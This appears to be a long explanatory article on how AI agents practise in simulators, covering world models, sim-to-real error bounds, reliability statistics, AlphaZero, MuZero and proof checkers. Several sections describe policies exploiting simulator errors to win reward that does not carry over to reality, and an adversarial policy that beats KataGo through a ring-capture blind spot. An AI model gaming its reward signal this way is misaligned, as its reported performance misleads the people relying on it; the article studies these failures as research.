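# Practising in simulation as a way to make AI agents reliable, and where the practice fails to carry over to the real world

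## What it means for an agent to practise in simulation

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and sees the result of each. Examples include a program that plays Go, a robot arm that sorts parts, and a language model that repairs software by running commands and reading their output. An agent practises in simulation when it rehearses and makes its mistakes in an imitation of the place where it will work, before acting in the real one. Engineers have long trained game programs and robots this way, and have more recently begun to train language-model agents, which work on websites, in code and with customers. It is still unclear how far such practice can make an agent reliable at a task it has never done before.

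All of these agents run the same loop. At each step the agent receives an observation (a camera image, a board position, the text of a web page) and chooses an action. The environment returns a new observation and sometimes a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and is usually a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes many attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to high reward more likely and actions that led to low reward less likely. Nobody has to show the agent the right action, but learning can take millions of attempts, because one score at the end of a long attempt carries little information about which actions earned it.

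In the real environment each attempt costs time, and may cost a broken gripper or an angry customer. A simulator is anything that answers the agent's action with a made-up result instead. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write down what a learned simulator has to supply:

$$P(s', o', r \mid s, a)$$

A simulator gives the probability of each next state $s'$, next observation $o'$ and reward $r$, given the present state $s$ and the action $a$. The state is whatever one would need to know to predict the future. Often the agent can't see it and has to infer it from its past observations and actions. This description fits simulators whether or not they were learned from data, but the two kinds get their probabilities from different sources.

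### Four kinds of simulator

Some tasks have complete rules, so a program can simulate them exactly. In Go, for example, the rules determine which position follows each move. A policy that beats an opponent in simulation will therefore also beat the same opponent in a real game.

A simulator can only approximate a physical system. To simulate a robot, engineers write equations for rigid bodies, contact, friction and motors, and measure or guess the constants. The simulator can run much faster than real time and in thousands of copies. Its errors come from whatever the engineers left out or measured badly, such as a worn gear or a delay in the camera.

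A world model replaces a simulator's equations with a network trained on records of actions and what followed them, so people can build one without understanding the environment. But the data supports the network's predictions only in situations like those recorded, and a policy often reaches other situations during training.

Language models have added a fourth kind, the language world model, which writes the response that a computer, a website or a person would give. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these under the name of text world models. The systems it describes vary widely in how much they draw on real environments. WebWorld uses 1.06 million trajectories collected from the real web. Simia started from a handful of examples and had a language model play the user, the agent and the environment at once, which produced more than 90,000 invented transitions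 with no access to the real environment. In a hybrid approach, a language model writes a program that serves as the simulator. The program's responses are consistent from one run to the next, though it may still misrepresent what it imitates.

### When the practice happens

Most practice in simulation happens during training. Developers pick the simulator and the tasks, the agent runs episodes, and whatever it learned is fixed in the network before anyone uses it. If the simulator is a world model and the agent never interacts with the real environment during training, this is called imagination training.

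An agent can also use a simulator in the middle of a task, to try out several possible actions before committing to one. Chess programs do this at every move. Some web agents similarly predict what page each candidate click would bring up. This is decision-time simulation, and it usually leaves the agent's policy unchanged. It also tends to look only a short way ahead. In one experiment that Li and colleagues review, brief descriptions of what would change on a page worked about as well as predictions of the whole page over short horizons, but got worse fastest as the plans grew longer.

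In the most ambitious version, the agent practises on its own initiative. When it meets an unfamiliar task and judges that it would probably fail, it finds or builds a simulator of the task, rehearses, and acts when it is ready. The agent, rather than a developer, chooses the simulator and decides when it has practised enough. This is a different skill from being good at any particular task. It is closer to what researchers call meta-learning, which means training on many tasks to learn how to learn new ones.

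### From Dyna to language models

The best-known early design is Dyna, which Richard Sutton published in 1991. A Dyna agent uses each real step to update both its policy and a model of how the environment behaves. Before the next real step, it draws a number of imagined steps from the model and learns from them as if they had happened. In the maze example in Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, an agent with no imagined steps needs about 25 episodes to find a near-optimal route, while an agent with 50 imagined steps for each real one needs about three. The appeal of the method is that computation replaces real trials, though a small maze that never changes is especially easy to model.

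In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller with a separate predictive module. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the best-known modern work, David Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), as a revival of that design with better tools. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent had an encoder that compressed each video frame into a short code, a recurrent network that predicted the next code, and a small controller that chose actions. In one test, a scene from the shooting game VizDoom, the agent had to dodge fireballs that monsters threw from across a room. The controller practised only inside the network's imitation of the scene, then played the actual game with no further training.

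It mattered how they set up the imitation. As Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, the conference version of the work, explain, they made the generated game noisier and more uncertain than it needed to be, because this helped to stop the controller from taking advantage of the network's mistakes. So the problem of a policy that learns the simulator's errors was there from the start of the modern work. (It also bears remembering that the "reality" in this experiment was itself a video game.)

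Later systems such as Dreamer and MuZero scaled up learning and planning inside learned models. Li and colleagues date the rapid growth of this work on language-model agents to 2025, and by 2026 it covered web browsing, code, tool use and conversation.

### Why reliability is harder than capability

An agent is capable of a task if it can succeed at all, and reliable if it rarely fails when it repeats the same kind of task. A single success shows that an agent is capable but is very little evidence that it is reliable.

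Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$ independently of the others, and a single failure makes the whole task fail. The agent then completes the task with probability $p^{100}$, which is about 37% when $p$ is 99% and about 90% when $p$ is 99.9%. To improve from 99% to 99.9% per step, the agent has to eliminate nine of every ten errors.

Errors compound over many steps in simulators too. Li and colleagues cite a study in which language world models predicted the next observation with about 99% accuracy in structured text environments such as ALFWorld, a game of household chores. If the errors were independent, a 100-step practice run would have only a 37% chance of containing no wrong predictions.

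High reliability also takes many attempts to check. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs to see about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. Few people can run that many with a real robot or real customers, but a fast simulator may finish them in an afternoon.

An agent becomes much more reliable if it can notice and repair its errors. If it errs on 1% of steps and catches a share $r$ of those errors before they do harm, its rate of uncaught errors is $0.01(1-r)$ per step. An agent that catches half of its errors finishes about 61% of 100-step tasks, and one that catches nine in ten finishes about 90%, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and catches none. For much office and software work, catching errors is probably easier than avoiding them. But this works only for errors that leave a visible trace and that the agent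 can undo. If one error in five is irreversible (a payment sent, a glass dropped), even an agent that catches all the others finishes only about 82% of tasks. Practice in simulation could also help an agent learn to recognise its own mistakes, since it can make them there safely.

The assumption that attempts are independent is shakier. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures what AI agents can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. METR estimates both by fitting one curve of success against task length, mostly on software tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around its 50% horizon, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded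 on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a fair coin toss, all six runs on a task would have succeeded less than 2% of the time. So a good part of what looks like unreliability comes from particular tasks that the agent can't do, and more attempts at those won't help unless it learns between attempts.

The 80% horizons of recent models are roughly four to ten times shorter than their 50% horizons, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a commentator's page that takes its values from METR's data file as of October 2026. The page gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, it gives about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of task, the difference would be only about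 threefold, so the larger difference again suggests that tasks differ in more than their length.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, and only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) have measured human times. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and the result would be sensitive to any that were broken. Extending the Mythos Preview curve to 99% gives a horizon of three or four minutes, but this is a very rough guess. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so any horizon in that range is poorly determined.

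An alternative to practice is to wait for better models. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates. With a doubling time of about 129 days and a fourfold to tenfold gap between the two, the 80% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in roughly eight to fourteen months. If the trend holds, next year's model will complete 80% of the time the tasks that this year's model completes 50% of the time, without having practised those particular tasks.

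That argument is weaker for work outside the benchmark. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR's update of November 2026 estimated that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about a working week. Yet OpenAI estimated that in October agents finished 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, double the share in March, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The two sets of tasks are not strictly comparable, but a benchmark of clean, automatically scored tasks is a kind of imitation of work, and success in it has carried over only in part.

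### The idea in four premises

The strongest claim for practice in simulation is that an agent could become reliable at almost any new task with hardly any real trials. This claim depends on four premises.

1. The agent can obtain a good simulator of the new task.
2. It can practise there until failure is rare.
3. Success in the simulator means success in reality.
4. The skill of doing all this can be learned on some tasks and used on others.

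In a weaker version without the last premise, human engineers supply the simulator for each task. This is enough for a Go program or a racing drone, but not for a general assistant given a task its developers didn't anticipate.

It seems better to judge a simulator by how well it predicts what the real environment does, and to leave open whether that is enough for success to carry over. If a "good" simulator were defined as one whose successes carry over, the third premise would be true by definition and the argument would depend entirely on the first. The sim-to-real gap is an agent's success rate in the simulator minus its success rate in reality, so the real failure rate is the simulated failure rate plus the gap. An agent that fails once in 1,000 simulated attempts and has a gap of five percentage points will fail about once in 20 real attempts. More practice in the simulator can at best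 remove the one failure in 1,000, and it may widen the gap if the agent learns the simulator's errors.

Measuring the gap between the simulator and the real world also takes real trials. If an agent needed 3,000 of them to establish that its simulator could be trusted, practising in simulation would save very little, unless the same simulator were then used for many other tasks.

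## How an error in the simulator becomes a failure in the world

An agent can do worse in the real world than in simulation for three reasons. Small simulator errors can add up over a long task. Training can teach the agent to exploit simulator errors that raise its score. And some real situations never occur in the simulator, so the agent can't practise them. Each problem needs different remedies, and someone still has to test the finished agent in the real world, which takes a great many trials if failures are rare.

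### Small errors add up

Theorists measure how wrong a simulator is at a single step by total variation distance. They take the probability that the simulator gives to each possible next state, subtract the real probability, add up the sizes of the differences and halve the sum:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} \left| P_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s,a) - P_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s,a) \right|$$

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. It is also the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. If a gripper drops a part 3% of the time in reality and 2% in the simulator, and nothing else differs, the distance is 0.01.

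Suppose the distance is at most $e$ for every state and action. We can then bound the difference between a fixed policy's simulated and real success rates after $H$ steps as follows.

1. Start the simulator and the real environment in the same state, and let the policy choose the same action in both.
2. Two distributions at distance $e$ share $1-e$ of their probability. One can therefore draw the two next states jointly, in such a way that they match with probability at least $1-e$.
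3. If they match, the policy faces the same situation in both places, and the same argument covers the next step. The two runs stay identical for all $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^H$.
4. Identical runs both succeed or both fail, so only the remaining runs can contribute to a gap.

$$\left| p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}} \right| \le 1-(1-e)^H \le He$$

With $e = 0.001$ and 100 steps, the simple bound $He$ allows a gap of 10 percentage points, and the exact expression allows 9.5. With $e = 0.01$, the simple bound is 100 points, which guarantees nothing, and the exact one is 63 points, which is hardly more useful. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 points over 100 steps, $e$ would have to be about 0.00001.

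This kind of reasoning comes from the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) while studying how much experience an agent needs before it can safely plan with its own model of the environment. The step-by-step version above follows *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024), which points out that the usual proofs overcount the error by adding a further $e$ at each step even after the simulator has gone wrong about everything. Lobel and Parr also showed that their bound can't be improved, using two environments that are identical except that in one of them the agent has a chance $e$ at every step of falling into a state that gives no reward and has no exit.

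The bound is often pessimistic because most errors are not traps. An agent that can see where it is can correct a small deviation before it grows. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner, Fu and colleagues replayed 450 steps of recorded actions from a simulated one-legged hopping robot 1,000 times in a learned model. The predictions spread out and lost the rhythm of the hops. But when the robot's policy ran in the model and could react to what happened, its total reward closely tracked its reward in the original environment. Still, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews the methods for controlling accumulated error and finds that none eliminates it, and that the problem is worst in tasks with a lot of physical contact or rich visual scenes.

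In another respect the bound is too optimistic about real simulators, because it assumes that $e$ holds everywhere. Developers usually measure a simulator's accuracy as an average over recorded data. A policy that behaves much like the one that produced the data will mostly stay where that average applies. *WoVR+* (2026) reports a test of this sort, using two robot policies that had not yet trained in the simulator. It covered three tasks, with 120 attempts at each combination of policy and task in a learned simulator and on the real robot. Simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.97, which is impressive, but this rests on only six pairs of numbers, and a high correlation doesn't mean that the rates were equal.

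### Training finds the errors

A policy that has never trained in a simulator encounters the simulator's errors only by chance. Training can make those encounters more frequent, because it reinforces any action that scores well, whether the action works or the simulator is wrong about it. In an example from *WoVR* (2026), the forerunner of WoVR+, the learned simulator generates video of a successful grasp, but the real robot misses when running the same policy. If training rewards such episodes, the policy gets better at producing grasps that succeed only in the simulator.

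Simply choosing the policy that scores best in simulation can produce a misleading result. Suppose 1,000 policies all succeed on 70% of real attempts, and the simulator's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The largest of the 1,000 errors is on average 3.24 standard deviations above zero, or about 16 points. The top-scoring policy therefore appears to succeed about 86% of the time, although it is no better than the rest. The average overestimate is about 8 points with ten policies and about 24 with a million, so the top score becomes less trustworthy as more policies are compared.

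Selection still helps when the policies' true success rates differ. If those rates also have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner appears about 23 points better than average but is actually about 11 points better. Assuming independent errors is also too pessimistic, because similar policies share many of the same errors. Reinforcement learning, however, can reach errors far larger than 5 points, because it repeatedly changes the policy in whichever direction raises the score instead of picking from a fixed random sample.

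*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks policy A above policy B when B does better in reality. The paper proves that, if the set of possible policies includes every small adjustment of the action probabilities, a simulator will put at least one pair in the wrong order unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or rates them all equal. This remains true if one considers only nearly optimal policies.

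The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, but it doesn't establish how much the misranked policies differ or whether training would find them. Because a tiny inversion may not matter, the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before inversions above a chosen size become possible. If the reward per step is at most 1 and the designer tolerates an inversion of 1 in total reward, the safe horizon is about 33 steps when $e$ is 0.001 and 11 steps when $e$ is 0.01. These horizons are shorter than the earlier bound might suggest because the agent here collects reward at every step, so an early error can affect all the reward that follows.

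A recent experiment shows how hard it can be to notice when a policy exploits a simulator's errors. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) built a small learned model of a battle game in which two teams of five heroes fight over lanes and towers. Kieto trained a policy only in 1,400-step games simulated by the model, then tested it in the actual game against the game's built-in neural-network opponent. In two runs, the policy repeatedly climbed to about 30 wins in 60 games, then fell to eight or fewer after only four to six more rounds of training. A much lower learning rate did not change how many updates the collapse took.

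Nothing that Kieto measured inside the imagined games tracked the fall in real wins. Imagined reward, imagined deaths and the policy's randomness each had a correlation with real wins of 0.37 or less in size, so a developer watching only the simulator would have had no reason to stop the training. In the real game, kills and deaths fell along with wins, which showed that the policy was learning not to fight. Avoiding combat scored well in the imagined game because it penalised deaths and gave too much reward for gaining experience safely.

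### Keeping a policy away from the errors

One remedy is to keep the simulated episodes short. Janner and colleagues started each one from a state that the agent had actually visited and imagined only a few steps from there. Their first theoretical bound, taken literally, implied that the agent should imagine no steps. They then measured how fast a model's error grows as the policy moves away from the one that gathered the data. The error grew more slowly when the model was trained on more data, which was enough to justify short episodes.

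In the hopping task, Janner and colleagues found that imagined episodes of a single step kept much of the benefit, and that lengths rising from one step to 15 worked best. Episodes of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 the model was too inaccurate to be useful. On a four-legged robot, the method did as well after 300,000 steps in the original environment (itself a physics simulator) as a standard method without a model did after three million. They saw little sign that the policies exploited the models' errors, and the models tended to underestimate how well the policies would perform. But the agent collected data from the original environment throughout, and a 15-step episode is too short to cover a 1,000-step task from start to finish.

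Another approach is to penalise the policy for going where the model is uncertain. Developers train several networks on the same data. The networks' predictions agree where the data is plentiful and diverge where it is thin, so the amount of disagreement indicates how uncertain the model is. The algorithm can subtract the disagreement from the reward or, as in MOReL, end the episode at any uncertain step. However, the agent may never try a good action that is missing from the data. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) show this in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* with a choice between two levers. The data covers only one lever, which gives a reward half the time. Under a heavy penalty, the agent keeps pulling that lever even when the other would give more reward.

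Their work also complicates the advice to limit the model's errors by keeping episodes short. They dropped the penalty and let each imagined episode run until the disagreement among 100 networks exceeded anything in the recorded data. Episodes often lasted 64 to 512 steps. With the strictest cut-off they tried, which ended episodes much sooner, the average score on 12 simulated walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. When an imagined episode stops early, the learning algorithm has to estimate the remaining reward, and without a penalty those estimates were far too high.

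Ni and colleagues don't show that long episodes are better in general. The best cautious method scored 83.6 on the same datasets, and on a set of maze tasks their method scored 28.8, while the best rival that used a model scored 64.9. As is customary in the field, they also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing finished policies in the true environment. Such tests are easy to run on a benchmark, but on a real robot they would count as real trials.

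Another remedy is to keep the policy close to behaviour known to work. Kieto penalised departures from the policy that had done best so far in the real game, and replaced that reference policy only when a new one beat it on fresh games. Meanwhile, a separate process kept retraining the model on the policy's latest real games. The original model was well calibrated on its own training data, but in games the policy played it predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as occurred. After retraining, its prediction was within 16% of the actual number. With everything else held fixed, using the retrained model raised the real win rate by 9.2 points.

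With both measures in place, the collapses stopped and the policy won 70.2% of 600 fresh games, up from 33.7%. It played all of these games on one of the game's two sides. On the other side it won none, and neither did the built-in opponent when it played itself. The policy never trained directly on a real game, but Kieto used about 46,000 of them, mostly to choose between versions. The selection effect appeared even with real games. The version that had looked best before these measures won 45% of its 60 selection games but 34% of fresh ones.

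Other developers try to ensure that an agent gains little by learning the simulator's errors. Ha and Schmidhuber did this by adding noise. Domain randomisation, which is common in robotics, does it by varying the simulator's properties from episode to episode. All of these methods address what the simulator gets wrong, but they do much less about what it leaves out.

### What never happens in the simulator

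If a simulated website's payment page never times out, an agent can practise on it a million times without learning what to do when a real one does. If the page times out in one real task in 200, and the agent then always pays twice, its real success rate can't exceed 99.5%, however well it does in the simulator. More practice in the same simulator won't reveal the problem, and may make the agent quicker to assume that a payment has failed when it sees no confirmation.

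Omissions like this barely affect a simulator's measured accuracy. Leaving out an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step adds only 0.0001 to the total variation distance, and a test on 1,000 recorded steps would have about a 90% chance of not including the event. Yet the event would occur in about 1% of 100-step tasks, which is ten times the failure rate that 99.9% reliability allows.

Penalties for uncertainty, measured by how much the networks disagree, don't help much either. If the event is missing from the recorded data and the moments before it look ordinary, all the networks will predict that nothing unusual happens. They agree because they share the same gap in their data, so the penalty stays low. If the missing event is a hazard, the agent can exploit the omission by taking a route that is dangerous in reality but that the simulator doesn't penalise.

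In Kieto's game the omission was partial. The model produced only 17% of the real stuns (attacks that briefly stop a hero from acting), and heroes died less often in it than in the real game, by a factor of 2.4. The policy's play had matching weaknesses. Its heroes grouped together 9% of the time, compared with 54% for the built-in opponent, and a stun preceded 7% of its kills, compared with 26% of the opponent's. It won by applying pressure across the whole map and lost 3.3 heroes for each one it killed. Kieto infers that the policy took on the model's strengths and weaknesses mechanic by mechanic. That seems right, although Kieto didn't add the missing stuns to see whether the play changed.

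Kearns and Singh proposed a principled way to handle what a model omits. Their agent counts a state as known only after it has tried every action there many times, and treats everything else as a single unknown region. It then computes whether it can do nearly as well as possible within the known states. If it can't, it uses its model to plan a route into the unknown region, then follows that route in the real environment, because planning with the model can't substitute for going there.

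An agent can learn about a hazard by trying every action in the real world if a bad outcome would do little harm. That would be too dangerous for a car on black ice, so developers have to put such hazards into the simulator by hand, using accident reports, other agents' logs, or an engineer's imagination. How well that works depends on what people have already recorded or thought of.

### How many real trials it takes to be sure

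A simulated success rate says nothing about events outside the simulator, so the last check has to be a real one. Suppose an agent fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials. Its chance of getting through all of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $\exp(-np)$, which drops to 5% when $np$ is about 3. After $n$ clean trials, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, with the title *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

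This is where the figure of 3,000 clean trials for 99.9% reliability comes from. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. An agent needs to be better than the target to have a good chance of passing, since one that really fails once in 1,000 attempts has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. An agent that fails a tenth as often would pass about three times in four. The trials also have to resemble the agent's future work, and strictly speaking the count restarts after any change to the agent. *WoVR+* used 120 trials per policy and task, which could not show a failure rate below 2.5% even if every trial succeeded.

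Driverless cars are the best-known case. In their 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a magazine account of the report, explains that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. This is the rule of three again, with miles as trials. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, and at the time no developer had logged much more than a million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide the evidence before the cars went on sale.

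Ten years later, Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, has covered almost exactly that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 55 more such crashes over the same distance. At the reported rate, its cars were in about three, whoever was at fault.

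This is strong evidence about serious crashes, partly because they are much more common than deaths. At the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, about 14 million miles without a serious crash would be enough to show an improvement. The evidence is weaker for deaths alone, which Waymo's published rates don't separate from serious injuries. Even if there had been no deaths, 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million needed to show that the cars match the human rate. The evidence is also weaker when divided by city. In Atlanta the cars had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, which by the rule of three puts their rate below 0.35 per million miles. The human rate there is 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone can't yet show that the cars are safer than people.

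Waymo has also driven billions of miles in simulation, where engineers can repeat as often as they like a situation that a real car might meet once in a million miles. They can't count those miles as real ones in the $3/n$ formula, because simulated miles without a failure limit only the failure rate in the simulator. Waymo calls its road record "retrospective validation" and says it uses a separate safety case to judge whether its cars are ready. It had to decide from other evidence that the cars were fit to drive themselves before it could collect 271 million driverless miles.

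## Go, chess and proofs, where the simulator is exact

A practice game of Go inside a computer is a real game of Go, and a program can play millions of them in a day. A driverless-car company, by contrast, can't count simulated miles as real ones, because its simulator may differ from the road. If practice in simulation can make an agent reliable anywhere, it should do so in Go.

### How AlphaZero practised

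In 2017, the research company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, given only the rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability $p$ for each possible move and an estimate $v$ of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

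An untrained network plays at random, so AlphaZero needs a way to find better moves than those its network suggests. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a form of decision-time simulation. Before each move, the program follows 800 lines of play from the current position. Within a line, it favours moves with a high probability from the network, a good average result so far, and few previous visits. When it reaches a new position, it uses the network's estimate for that position to update the average for every move on the way there. Each move's share of visits then gives its probability in a new set, $\pi$. These probabilities are usually better than the network's own, $p$, because they take into account what the moves lead to.

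AlphaZero chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends with a result $z$. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is small if the network's estimate was close to the actual result, and the second is small if its move probabilities were close to those from the search. The third keeps the weights from growing too large. The network therefore learns to produce immediately what previously took 800 lines of search, and the next search starts from a better network.

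AlphaZero played 44 million practice games of chess in nine hours, 24 million of shogi in 12 hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours, using 5,000 specialised chips. In 100-game matches against leading programs, it then beat Stockfish at chess with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo at shogi with 90 wins and eight losses. At Go, it won 60 games to 40 against a version of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, that had trained for three days.

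Skill acquired this way carries over to games against people with little sign of the sim-to-real gap found with other simulators, because a position has the same legal moves and the same winner whoever is playing. ELF OpenGo, another team's open version of AlphaZero, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). From 20 straight wins, we can be 95% confident only that the program would lose fewer than about 14% of such games.

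AlphaZero's skill at one game did not carry over to others. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. The training algorithm does work across games, but people wrote it, so AlphaZero is not evidence that an agent can learn how to practise.

### Doing without the rules

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out which position follows each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaces those rules with a learned world model. In the paper's program, MuZero, one network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A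 third predicts the best move and the eventual result from a hidden state. The search then runs entirely on hidden states.

To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game and runs the networks forward five steps, using the actions played in that game. Training adjusts all three networks together so that their predictions match the recorded rewards, the results, and the moves the search preferred. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble the board, so the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect those three quantities, such as the scenery in a video game, and has fewer things to get wrong.

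MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, its learned model was as good for planning as the exact rules, even in searches about 100 times longer than those in training. MuZero also set a record on 57 Atari video games, but there the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulated lines per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the model was less accurate.

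MuZero used its model to plan, but it played every training game in the actual environment, which supplied the results, so this was not imagination training. Its main Atari scores took 20 billion frames of each game, or more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. A version trained on less data used 200 million frames, about 39 days of play, and reached a much lower median score, though still seven times a human tester's. So an agent can learn without being told the rules if it gets an enormous number of real trials. That many trials were practical here because the real environment was itself a fast program.

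### Code and proofs

Software and mathematics share some of this advantage. A coding agent can run its program and see what the computer does with it. A mathematical agent can use a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows by the rules of logic.

A checker makes reliability much easier, because the agent can discard its failures before anyone relies on them. If each attempt at a theorem independently has a 1% chance of success, an agent that makes 500 attempts has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one valid proof, which Lean can then identify. A player can't discard failures this way in Go or chess, because a lost game can't be taken back.

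Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to Lean. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, it solved three of the six problems after people translated them into Lean. For each hard problem, it generated many variations and practised on them before finding a full proof, which took days in some cases. Of the systems described so far, AlphaProof is the closest to an agent that rehearses an unfamiliar task until it can do it.

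By late 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A proof of it made with AI appeared in November. The results alone don't show how much practice with proof checkers contributed to them, but in mathematics failed attempts do little harm and good ones are easy to keep.

The remaining errors are in what people ask the machine to check. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person may have translated the problem into that statement wrongly. Software tests are weaker because they try only some inputs. A program that gives a wrong answer on one input in 1,000 will pass 100 random tests about 90% of the time, and training will then reward it as if it were correct.

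### How weak players beat KataGo

In Go, the next position a player faces depends on the opponent's reply as well as on the rules. In self-play a copy of the agent chooses that reply, so practice can differ from games against other opponents. In theory this needn't matter, because idealised versions of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues tested whether that holds for KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, which learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did.

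Researchers trained an attacker to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its move in any position, but couldn't see its weights. It trained with AlphaZero's method, except that it learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network, not its own, to predict KataGo's replies. Because the attacker began with random play, it practised first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and then against versions that searched more before each move.

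A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker learned to induce KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing so early and trained another attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games, even though KataGo was searching 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

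The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges rings, typically estimating its own chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then used the same weakness to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally a hopeless handicap.

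Ordinary good play does not come close to that result. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, which PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* described as a first. But Shin received two extra stones, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds.

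KataGo's developer, David Wu, gave the likeliest explanation in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research. Fights between groups of stones take many forms. Self-play covers the ordinary ones well enough for the network to generalise, but it seldom produces rings, and what the network learns from other fights doesn't carry over to them. KataGo's simulator would have shown what happens to a surrounded ring if rings had come up often enough in the practice games. Even when a simulator has no errors, an agent practises only the situations that come up in it.

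Self-play can also teach the network to misjudge positions it does reach. If a position is lost but the opponent misses the winning reply, the game is recorded as a win and the network learns to value the position. In self-play the opponent has the same blind spots as the player, so it is likely to miss the same replies. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared self-play results with the outcomes under perfect play and found positions that a player should have lost but went on to win.

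More search before each move helped surprisingly little. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, about 2,400 times as many as before, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Searching that many positions takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The search follows the rules exactly, but it uses the network to choose which lines to explore and to evaluate where they lead, so the network's errors can cause the search to miss the danger too.

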